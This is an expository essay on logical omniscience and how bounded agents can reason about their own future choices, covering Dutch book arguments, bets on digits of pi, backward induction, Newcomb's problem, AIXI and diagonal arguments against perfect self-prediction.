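# Logical omniscience and how bounded agents can reason about their own future decisions

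## What is logical omniscience, and where is it assumed?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. Such an agent, if it knew the rules of chess, would also know the best move in every position, because the rules determine it. If it knew the definition of a prime number, it would know whether any number, however large, is prime. The standard formal theories of knowledge, probability and rational choice all describe logically omniscient agents, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists routinely apply those theories to people, firms and programs that are far from logically omniscient. Every real agent is a *bounded agent*, one with limited time, memory or computing power.

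The gap is easy to overlook when an agent reasons about a coin or the weather, but harder to overlook when it reasons about its own later choices, because those depend on reasoning it has not yet done.

### The vocabulary of belief and choice

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the credence an agent gives to A supposing B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), if P(B) is above zero. In Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational credence, an agent that learns B adopts its old P(A | B) as its new credence in A.

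Theories of choice use *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the option will have that outcome. If utility is counted in dollars, a ticket that pays $10 if it rains has an expected utility of $3 to someone whose credence in rain is 0.3. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation an agent might face, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it".

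### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, took its modern form from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It describes beliefs in terms of possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things might be. An agent believes a statement when the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible. For example, a detective who has narrowed the suspects to the butler and the gardener, both of whom would have used the back door, believes that the culprit used the back door.

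Skipper and Bjerring derive logical omniscience in a few lines in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Suppose an agent believes A, and B is a logical consequence of A. Then A is true in every world the agent considers possible. B is also true in all of those worlds, because a logical consequence of A is true in every possible world where A is true. So the agent believes B, however long the proof from A to B is. The agent also believes every tautology, because a tautology is true in all possible worlds.

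The same result follows from the axioms, without using possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* derives it from one rule and one axiom. The rule is that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. The axiom is that an agent that knows both A and "if A then B" also knows B. When "if A then B" is a theorem, the agent knows it by the rule, so if the agent knows A, it also knows B by the axiom.

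Early in his 1962 book, Hintikka called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q merely because they know p and q follows, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". His first remedy was to reinterpret the formulas. If q follows from what a person knows, then q is "defensible" for that person and its denial "indefensible", whether or not the person has noticed. Critics objected that this applies a term of blame to propositions when the shortcoming is in the person's reasoning. On a more modest reading, the logic describes what is implicit in an agent's knowledge. Such a description may be useful to someone studying the agent from outside, even if the agent could never work out what is implicit, but it does not settle what the agent can act on. Hintikka (1989) called the assumption that people know all the consequences of what they know "obviously mistaken", and granted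 that it seemed a grave objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment.

### Certainty about every tautology

The laws of probability make the same assumption about degrees of belief, or credences. The three basic laws are that every credence lies between 0 and 1, that every tautology has credence 1, and that if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. The second law explicitly requires omniscience about tautologies.

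Omniscience about consequences follows from the probability axioms by a short calculation. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so the credence in "A or not-B" is P(A) + P(not-B), which cannot exceed 1. Since "B or not-B" is a tautology, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). So P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, which means P(A) ≤ P(B). An agent must be at least as confident of a consequence as of what it follows from, however hard the consequence is to see. If A and B entail each other, the inequality holds in both directions and the two credences must be equal, even if A is a transparent description of a mathematical fact and B is an impenetrable description of the same fact.

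Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, contrasts this with the case of a first-year logic student who has just learned the method of truth tables. The student has to work out whether Peirce's law is a tautology. The law says that if ((if p then q) then p), then p, and a four-row truth table shows that it is a tautology. The student is unsure at first and grows more confident as each row comes out true. Most people would call that good reasoning, but by the second law, the student was irrational until the last row was complete. The standard theory also cannot describe the student's growing confidence because, as Skipper and Bjerring point out, an agent cannot learn what it is already certain of.

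Logical omniscience is also assumed in ordinary scientific inference. A Bayesian updating on evidence needs the probability of that evidence given each hypothesis. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that this requires knowing what each hypothesis implies, and working that out may be most of the labour.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for accepting laws with such consequences is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a credence as a betting price. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain regards 60 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own prices but together lose the agent money whatever happens.

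An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay a bookmaker $1.20 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences violate any of the laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* goes through the laws one by one. For a tautology, a single bet is enough. If the logic student has credence 0.7 in Peirce's law, the bookmaker pays the student 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Peirce's law is true. Since it is true, the student has to pay out $1 and loses 30 cents. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse theorem in 1955, which shows that, with suitable limits on the bets, nobody can guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability.

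The bookmaker needs very different knowledge in the two examples, although they look alike. In the first, the bookmaker only has to see that it will either rain or not rain. In the second, the bookmaker has to know that Peirce's law is a tautology to tell which side of the bet to take.

Losing a bet to a better-informed opponent does not show that the loser is irrational. Someone who has seen how a coin landed can take money from anyone who has not, even if the loser made no mistake. The Dutch book argument therefore works only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. Its defenders usually state this condition for empirical matters but tend to leave it tacit for logical ones, where it causes trouble. Suppose a student does not know that Peirce's law is a tautology. A bookmaker who does know has the same advantage as the person who saw the coin, and a bookmaker who does not know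 has no sure profit to collect. The bookmaker can meet the condition and still be sure of a profit on every tautology only if the agent already knows them all, which is what the argument was meant to show that rationality requires.

Pettigrew, developing a 1967 idea of the philosopher Ian Hacking's, finds the same gap in the phrase "however things turn out". A sure loss is a loss in every world of some set, and the argument yields the full laws of probability only if that set contains no logically impossible worlds. But the student has not yet ruled out a world in which Peirce's law fails. If the set contains every world the agent has not ruled out, the bet against the student is no longer a sure loss, and the argument supports a weaker rule that permits logical ignorance. James Joyce's newer argument for the probability laws, which rests on accuracy rather than on bets, also compares credences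 across a set of worlds, so it too depends on which worlds are in the set.

The Dutch book argument does not justify the full laws even if "sure" is read more leniently. If a sure loss has to be one that somebody can foresee, then a person may violate the laws over an unproved theorem without any foreseeable loss. Requiring instead that a mechanical procedure can detect the loss does not help, because no such procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The argument gives a bounded agent good reason to avoid mistakes where the logic is obvious, such as the one about rain, but much less reason to be certain of theorems that no one in the market has proved. It is harder to say what should replace the full laws, and philosophers and computer scientists have offered several formal answers.

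### A bet on a digit of pi

In decision theory, the assumption is that the agent knows what each option yields. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes the standard theory as one in which an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its choice. For instance, a map gives a traveller all the information that determines the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and a logically omniscient traveller would know that route without having to search for it.

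Bets on remote digits of pi are the usual test case. The statistician Leonard Savage helped popularize the example early on, in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, an agent has two options. One pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain.

Arithmetic determines the digit, so a logically omniscient agent gives credence 1 to its true value and credence 0 to the alternative. The first option is therefore worth exactly 1 or 0 to that agent, which takes the bet if it is worth 1 and the sure payment if it is worth 0. The standard theory's only advice for everyone else is to compute the digit and then choose. This advice is useless because 10^100 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even for an earlier digit, the computation could easily cost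 more than the prize.

Most people find this choice easy. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance with the resources at hand, the sensible credence is 0.5, so the first option is worth 0.5 and the agent should take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues agree, and think a theory of rational choice should explain this judgement. As far as they know, though, it is an open question whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. They also doubt that any theory could give the right odds for each mathematical question the first time an agent meets it, so they ask only that an agent facing many such bets learn to value them well.

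### Logical and empirical uncertainty

The credence of 0.5 in the pi bet expresses a different kind of uncertainty from the credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. *Empirical uncertainty*, as in the coin toss, is uncertainty about which of several consistent descriptions fits the world, and observation reduces it. *Logical uncertainty*, sometimes called computational uncertainty, is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes, such as the output of a computation one has not run. One can reduce it by thinking.

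Both empirical and logical uncertainty can concern an answer that is already settled. Bloom and Demski note that air currents and muscle movements may completely determine the result of a coin toss. Someone who lacks measurements of these is empirically uncertain about the result. If the same person had all the measurements and the laws of motion but no time to calculate, any remaining uncertainty would be logical.

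The standard laws of probability do not allow an agent to be uncertain about a logical falsehood in the way it is uncertain about a coin flip. Bloom and Demski show this with a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi (the 10^100-th) is odd. Suppose the agent gives "odd" and "even" credence 0.5 each. One of the two is logically false, and in classical logic a logical falsehood implies every statement, including "I will win a billion dollars". The laws require an agent to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself, so the agent must be at least 50 per cent confident of winning the billion, and should value the bet at $500 million or more. The coin does not cause this problem, because "heads" and "tails" are each consistent with everything else the agent believes.

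### Where the idealisation is harmless

For many purposes, assuming logical omniscience does little harm. Pettigrew's example is an inquiry into a coin's bias, with two hypotheses about the chance of heads and a record of twenty tosses. Suppose the chance is either 1/2 or 3/4, the two are equally likely at the outset, and fifteen of the tosses land heads. The second hypothesis makes the observed sequence about 13.7 times as probable as the first does, so the agent's credence in it rises from 0.5 to about 0.93. The agent only needs to know that a toss that isn't heads is tails, and to do some easily checked arithmetic. Bayesian methods first proved themselves on problems like this.

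Others defend it as an ideal, like a frictionless plane in mechanics, and Pettigrew himself holds that it remains correct for agents with no limits on computation or storage. This defence is weakest when those limits are what is being studied. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security. Many codes are safe only because an eavesdropper cannot factor a large number in a reasonable time. The number is public and its factors follow from it, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would read every message, and we could not use a model with such an eavesdropper to tell a good code from a bad one. A similar problem arises in game theory when an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is too hard for the players to compute.

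An agent's own decisions are among these hard cases. Suppose an agent knows the procedure it uses to choose, and the beliefs and aims that go into it. Its choice in a given situation is then the output of a computation whose inputs it already has, so the choice is a logical consequence of what the agent knows. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that, for a present choice, an agent that always takes the best option and knows what every option is worth also knows which one it will select. Even a logically omniscient agent can be uncertain about later choices if they depend on observations it has not yet made. But it knows its whole policy, including what it would do after each possible observation.

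A bounded agent may not know what it would decide in a future situation. For example, a tenant deciding whether to sign a two-year lease may need to know whether they would accept a job abroad if offered one in the spring. They may have every fact that bears on the answer and still not know it, because they have not yet thought it through and the landlord wants the lease signed by Friday.

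## How does a logically omniscient agent account for its own influence?

A logically omniscient agent calculates its own later choices as part of working out the consequences of its present choice. A logically omniscient tenant would therefore have no trouble with the lease, because they could treat their answer to the job offer like any other fact about next spring, such as the date the rent goes up.

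### Working backwards from the last decision

The standard way to do this calculation is *backward induction*. The agent starts with the last decision it could face, works out what it would choose there, and uses the answer to value the decision before it. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, sets out the rules for a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice by the agent and each chance event. The value of an end point is the expected utility of its outcome. At a chance event, the value is the probability-weighted average of the branches' values. At a choice by the agent, it is the value of the best branch, since the agent will take it. Applying these rules from the ends back to the root gives the value of every possible first step.

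Taking the best branch assumes that the later self wants what the present self wants. If their aims differ, the agent has to base its calculation on the choice its later self will actually make, and value that choice by its present aims. Economists call an agent that does this *sophisticated*, and one that expects its later self to follow the present plan *naive*.

Hammond illustrates this with the voyage past the Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey*. Sailors can pass near the Sirens' island and get home early, or make a detour and get home late. Anyone who hears the Sirens sing chooses to stay on the island and dies there. Suppose getting home early is worth 10, getting home late 6, and dying 0. A naive sailor compares 10 with 6 and takes the direct route. A sophisticated sailor knows he would stay once he heard the singing, so he values the direct route at 0 and makes the detour.

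In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied people whose preferences change merely because time passes. For example, someone might count today's pleasures in full and all later ones at half. Offered 10 units of pleasure in a year or 15 in two years, they compare 5 with 7.5 and plan to wait for the 15. A year later they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz showed that when a pleasure's weight depends on how far off it is, people will reliably keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

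Everyone else can either precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or do what Strotz called consistent planning and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Backward induction finds that plan if the planner correctly predicts the later choices. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) attribute such changes of mind to an agent that "incorrectly anticipates her own actions". A logically omniscient agent that knows its own procedure cannot make that mistake, so it will have planned for any shift in its preferences.

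### Two doors and a large number

An example shows how much of this ease comes from omniscience. An agent can pay 2 to enter a room or stay out and receive 4. The room has two doors, and one has a prize worth 10 behind it. A notice at the entrance gives a large number and says that the prize is behind door A if the number is prime and behind door B otherwise.

A logically omniscient agent knows whether the number is prime, so it knows which door it will open and that the prize will be there. Entering is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so it enters.

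Suppose an agent cannot test the number in the time it has. If it expects its later self to pick a door by tossing a coin, the prize is worth 5 to it on average. Entering is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the agent stays out. If it will instead have a few minutes inside with a pocket calculator, and expects its later self to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, entering is worth 9 − 2 = 7, so it should go in. In general, if p is the probability that the later self chooses correctly, entering is worth 10p − 2, which is more than 4 whenever p is above 0.6.

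The agent that enters at 90 per cent has a useful belief about how good its later choice will be, but not about which door it will choose. People rely on this kind of belief whenever they agree to a meeting without knowing what they will say there.

Hammond's theory allows for this. When a tree is too large to analyse, the agent cuts off some of its branches and replaces each with an estimate of the value that the full calculation would have given. In the two-door case, this overestimates what a poor guesser will get. The full calculation would obviously find the prize every time, so every agent's estimate would be 10. An agent that used this estimate would enter, toss its coin and get 3 on average. It needs to estimate how well its later self will choose. Hammond describes a method for computer chess that comes closer to this. The computer plays out many games from a position, with some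 randomness in the moves, and uses the average score as the position's value.

### When someone else predicts the choice

Other people's actions often depend on what they expect the agent to do, so an ideal agent has to account for this influence too, which it doesn't have over facts such as whether a number is prime.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. It may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is never wrong, an outside observer can list what each policy earns.

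| Policy | Content of the opaque box | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | nothing | $1,000 |

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own procedure and the predictor's can draw up the same table, and if it chooses by the table, it takes one box. Evidential decision theorists usually reach the same answer by valuing an act according to the credences the agent would have on learning that it had performed the act. However, an agent already certain of its choice cannot value the other act this way, because it gives that act probability zero and would have to divide by zero.

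Causal decision theorists reject this way of choosing. They value an act only by what it causes, and taking one box today does not cause a prediction made yesterday. If q is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, taking that box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. This comparison uses the same q for both acts. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies the premise that permits this: if a decision is free, everything outside its future would have been the same had the agent decided otherwise.

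Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the same step as surgery on a diagram of causes and effects. The causal theorist cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's act, sets the act to each option in turn, and leaves everything upstream unchanged. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so a causal reasoner defects. Its identical twin also defects, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

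Leading decision theorists, including David Lewis and James Joyce, have defended defection in such cases. They can grant that an agent benefits from being a cooperator or a one-boxer before the prediction is made, and still hold that the agent faces a different question afterward. By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal calculation ignores logical connections, because it assigns a value to the impossible outcome in which one twin cooperates and the other defects. The objection is especially strong when the agent is logically omniscient and so knows that this outcome is impossible.

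The dispute remains unresolved. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. The dispute also arises when the predictor is imperfect. By evidential reasoning, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues suggest that milder versions of the problem are common, for instance when employers predict how trustworthy an employee will be.

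An ideal agent can at least hold either position without contradiction. If it chooses by the table, it knows that the opaque box is full and takes it alone. If it reasons causally, it knows that the opaque box is empty and takes both to get the $1,000.

### An offer that no ideal agent can answer

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the ideal agent does contradict itself. The agent is a program that must choose between two options. Option a0 pays 1/2 for certain. Option a1 pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows everything that follows from its program, and always takes the option it knows to be worth more.

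1. Suppose the program chooses a0. Then a1 is worth 1.
2. The agent knows this, because it is logically omniscient. Since 1 is more than 1/2, it chooses a1, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Suppose instead that the program chooses a1. Then a1 is worth 0.
4. The agent knows this too. Since 1/2 is more than 0, it chooses a0, which again contradicts the supposition.

The program has to choose one or the other, so no such agent exists. The argument has the same form as the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false.

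Steps 1 and 2 depend on a1 being worth 1 while the agent takes a0. But as Oesterheld and colleagues observe, an agent that takes a1 always gets 0. A table of policies like the one for Newcomb's problem would therefore list 1/2 for a0 and 0 for a1, and an agent that chose by the table would take a0 without contradiction. Oddly, though, it would take 1/2 while knowing that a1 is worth 1 as things stand. A causal decision theorist cannot accept that, because the run of the program that sets the payoff is a separate event that the present choice does not cause, and given what the agent knows about that run, a1 is the better option. The contradiction therefore arises for those who hold each option's value fixed while comparing the options, as the ordinary rule of taking the best option requires.

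Oesterheld and colleagues chose the offer for its simplicity and call it extreme and unrealistic, but they point out that ordinary games share its features. A penalty taker in football wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper does not expect. If both players could deduce where the kick would go, the taker would have reason to send it the other way.

### Choosing at random

Football players deal with this by being unpredictable, and the same remedy works for the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose the program chooses a1 with probability p, and the run that sets the payoff makes an independent random draw. Option a1 then pays 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 1 − p. This is more than a0 is worth if p is below 1/2, so the agent would always choose a1, and less if p is above 1/2, so it would always choose a0. At exactly 1/2 the options are equally good, and the agent has no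 reason to abandon its mixture. The agent knows its policy completely but doesn't know how the draw will come out, which logical omniscience allows because that uncertainty is empirical.

The mixture has an average payoff of 1/2, which is no more than the agent could have had by taking a0. A program that chooses a1 with probability p has an average payoff of (1 − p)(1/2 + p), so the best mixture sets p to 1/4 and averages 9/16. But an agent with that policy would know that a1 was worth 3/4, and by its own rule it would then choose a1 every time, so it has to settle for the lower payoff to stay consistent.

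The remedy also requires the two draws to be independent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), where CDT stands for causal decision theory, discusses a variant with two boxes. The agent may pay $1 for one of them or decline. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation declined. If the agent and its simulation each pick a box by tossing a separate fair coin, the agent finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If the two coins always agree, the agent always picks the empty box and loses $1, so its best policy is to decline.

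Random choice also causes trouble for Newcomb's problem. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls this restriction unmotivated. Without it, however, no predictor can be perfect against an agent who decides by flipping a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. A remote digit of pi could serve as the coin against a bounded predictor, but a logically omniscient predictor knows every digit, so the agent would need a physical coin.

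Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice. To predict such an agent exactly, an adversary would need its source code, the precise state of its machine, and the contents of any noisy input, such as a video stream. But they will not build this assumption into a theory of rational choice, because they can imagine agents that lack a private source of randomness and find it odd for a theory to depend on such agents being rare.

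They also object to a common standard for agents that can randomise, which is to keep *regret* low. Regret is the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of what the best available option would have given. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 but would have got 1 from the second, so its regret is 1/4. An agent that always takes the second option gets 1/4 and would have got the same from the first, so it has no regret. Minimising regret here means getting the lowest possible reward. A causal decision theorist might reply that the second agent made the best of a poor situation, but few people would design an agent to end up in that situation.

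### The agent outside its world

Choice is easy for the ideal agent because we assume what Everitt and colleagues call *dualism*, that the agent affects its environment only through its actions and that the environment contains no other information about the agent. This assumption is accurate for a program playing chess and harmless in the two-door example, but it is false in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Under dualism, each action has a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. If dualism fails, some hidden fact may influence both the agent's action and the outcome, as the agent's character does in Newcomb's problem. It is then unclear which distribution to assign to each action, and causal and evidential decision theorists assign different ones.

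The clearest formal example of an agent outside its world is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step k of a life that ends at step m:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

At every step, AIXI sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. The last sum runs over every program q that might be the environment and fits the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so short programs count for more. The rest of the formula is backward induction. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment may do next, and each "max" supplies AIXI's own later choice, on the assumption that AIXI can work it out.

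AIXI can consider every computable environment, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain an exact working copy of it. This excludes any environment where a predictor runs AIXI's program to set the payoff of a1. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to a man playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of buttons would do in each possible game. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in any of the games.

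*Reflective Oracles* (2015) places an ideal reasoner inside its world by giving the reasoner and the laws of physics access to the same oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer could. Real agents have no oracle. They are made of the same material as the rest of the world and are smaller than it, so they cannot store a complete model of it. Such an agent takes only one action, and it has to predict which one, because that is also a fact about the world.

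## Why can a bounded agent not compute its decisions in advance?

A bounded agent that tries to work out its later choices by backward induction usually runs out of time because the calculation is too large. A faster computer would help with that, but two other difficulties would remain. No prediction method can be right about every agent, since an agent may consult the prediction and do the opposite. And an agent that limits how long it thinks about each decision must also spend time setting those limits.

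### The cost of planning for everything

A complete plan specifies a response to every situation the agent might face, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If an agent makes one observation a day, with ten possible results, there are 10^30 possible histories after thirty days, and the agent will live through only one of them. Almost all of a complete plan therefore covers situations that never arise. An agent that waits for each observation before choosing its response has to choose only thirty responses.

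Games require a lot of computation for the same reason. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but may take 10^50 times too long. They call a behavior computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible if some program gives it on time on a particular machine. They hold that no program on a standard personal computer could play perfect chess within tournament time limits.

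An agent that wants to predict itself is also limited by space. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of the agent would have to be as big as the whole agent, which would leave no room for anything else.

Computing every decision in advance often takes too much time or memory, but this depends on the problem and the machine. Any laptop can work out a complete plan for noughts and crosses, and a better algorithm may make this feasible for a harder game.

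### An agent that defies its predictor

A more powerful computer would not remove the difficulty with self-reference. Suppose a program P is meant to predict which of two actions, 0 or 1, any agent will take, given a full description of the agent and its situation. We can use P to build an agent D whose action P predicts incorrectly.

1. D runs P on a description of D itself and its present situation. This is possible because a program can contain a complete copy of its own code.
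2. If P outputs 0, D takes action 1. If P outputs 1, D takes action 0. Either way, P's prediction is false.
3. If P never outputs anything, D never acts, and P has failed to predict that too.

So P fails to predict at least one agent. Since P could have been any program, the same is true of every predictor. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one in the 1930s to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

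The argument holds even though P has D's complete code, and D does not need to be intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone trying to map the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route.

### Predictions that reach the agent

Philosophers discussed versions of this argument for people before they discussed it for programs. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a scientist who can calculate what a person's brain is about to do and writes a description for the person to read. If the description concerns the person's breathing, the scientist can allow for the effect of reading it and still write an accurate one. But if it concerns the part of the brain that will register the description, believing it changes that part and makes the description out of date. MacKay concluded that such a description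 may be valid for onlookers who keep it to themselves, but that the person it describes would be wrong to believe it.

The scientist could try to write a description that assumes the person will believe it. *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice* (Feucht, 1999) sets out MacKay's answer, which is that such a prediction fails if the person does not believe it, while a prediction that ignores its own effect fails if the person does. Neither is a prediction that the person would be both right to believe and wrong to reject. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) contrasts this with the date of an eclipse, which everyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory is committed to accepting.

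This shows only that the person is not obliged to accept any prediction of this kind. If they do believe the prediction that takes into account the effect of their believing it, they have a correct belief about their own brain.

In MacKay's story, someone has to tell the person the prediction. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that an intelligent person can instead infer it by repeating the predictor's reasoning. His example is a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. For instance, if one dish is worth 5 to a diner and another is worth 3, proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than 2. The chooser also knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it.

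Suppose that information implies that the chooser will pick the soup. The chooser works this out too and picks something else, so the prediction is false. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false prediction or none. He compared this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each formal system in a large class has an unprovable formula, however much the system is strengthened. Similarly, learning more about the chooser makes some new predictions possible, but others always remain impossible. Scriven granted that the argument doesn't cover people who don't want to defy the predictor, such as a compulsive person or a rational, benevolent one.

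In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time at once to finish their calculations. They see no reason to believe this. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including the chooser's attempt to repeat the prediction, and the chooser has to repeat everything the predictor does. The more either of them calculates, the more the other has to calculate to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, the prediction fails unless the predictor makes a lucky guess.

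Scriven's argument still shows that for any given predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. It does not establish the conclusion he wanted, that a single chooser defeats every possible predictor. The diagonal argument has the same limit, because D contains a copy of P and some other program may predict D easily.

Lewis and Richardson's objection is strong against Scriven's claim about outside observers, but it does not apply when an agent predicts itself, because only one calculator is involved. If the agent finishes its prediction before it acts, it can defy that prediction. So an agent determined to defy its own predictions cannot also make correct ones in time to use them.

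*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, argues more generally that if an agent is free to choose between options, others cannot always predict its choice and neither can the agent, even with full information about the agent and its circumstances and even if the choice is not random. This claim is weaker than the view that deliberating agents can have no credences about what they will choose, but it also covers predictions by other people.

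Askell's example is a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. If Bob learns that the machine gives an action a probability of at least 50 per cent, he doesn't do it. If the probability is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he can't see its output, but then the researchers ask it what he will do when he is shown the output. Three assumptions now conflict:

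- The machine always predicts accurately.
- Bob always defies a prediction that he sees.
- Bob can see the machine's prediction.

We have to give up at least one of these assumptions, and Askell notes that people give up different ones in different paradoxes. In Turing's proof, we give up the perfect predictor. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller sets out to kill their own grandfather, most people give up the assumption that the traveller can succeed. For Bob and the machine, Askell leans towards giving up perfect prediction. But for self-prediction, it might be defensible to give up Bob's defiance. If he can't avoid forming an accurate belief about his action between intending it and doing it, he never gets the chance to defy the prediction.

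The phrase "even with full information" needs qualifying, because researchers who know the machine's output and Bob's rule can predict exactly what he will do, provided they don't tell him. The limit applies to predictions that reach the agent in time to affect the choice. The example also depends little on freedom, since the program D behaves just as Bob does. Askell thinks the limit may be real but is not especially worrying, because it arises where the prediction influences what it predicts.

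### Predicting faster than deciding

A bounded agent has a deadline, so it needs a prediction that arrives before the decision does. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether a general method could supply one. Lloyd treats agents, which he calls "deciders", as programs that answer yes-or-no questions. Turing's argument shows that no program can predict every decider if deciders have unlimited time. A general predictor does exist if each decider has only T steps to answer, where T grows with the lengths of the decider's description and the question, and silence counts as "no". The predictor runs the decider for T steps and reports the result.

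Lloyd then shows that no general predictor can always finish within T steps. If one could, we could build an agent G that takes a number k, uses the predictor to find how agent k answers question k, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G also works within the limit and has its own number, g. When G receives question g, it must give the opposite of agent g's answer to that question. But agent g is G, so G would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

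The proof adapts work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), whose time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The proof adds to the first diagonal argument by ruling out a general shortcut even where prediction is possible.

The theorem is about steps of computation, not seconds. An outsider with a faster computer could carry out the same steps sooner and know the answer before the agent does. Lloyd, for example, considers a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works. The agent can't outpace itself this way, because it predicts and decides on the same hardware.

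Lloyd concludes that no agent can know in general what it will decide without going through a process at least as demanding as the decision. The proof shows that any method that covers every agent must be slow for some of them, but it does not rule out a particular agent quickly foreseeing a particular choice. Lloyd adds that if a predictor is allowed to be wrong sometimes, better methods can keep lowering the failure rate, although each method must still fail some of the time.

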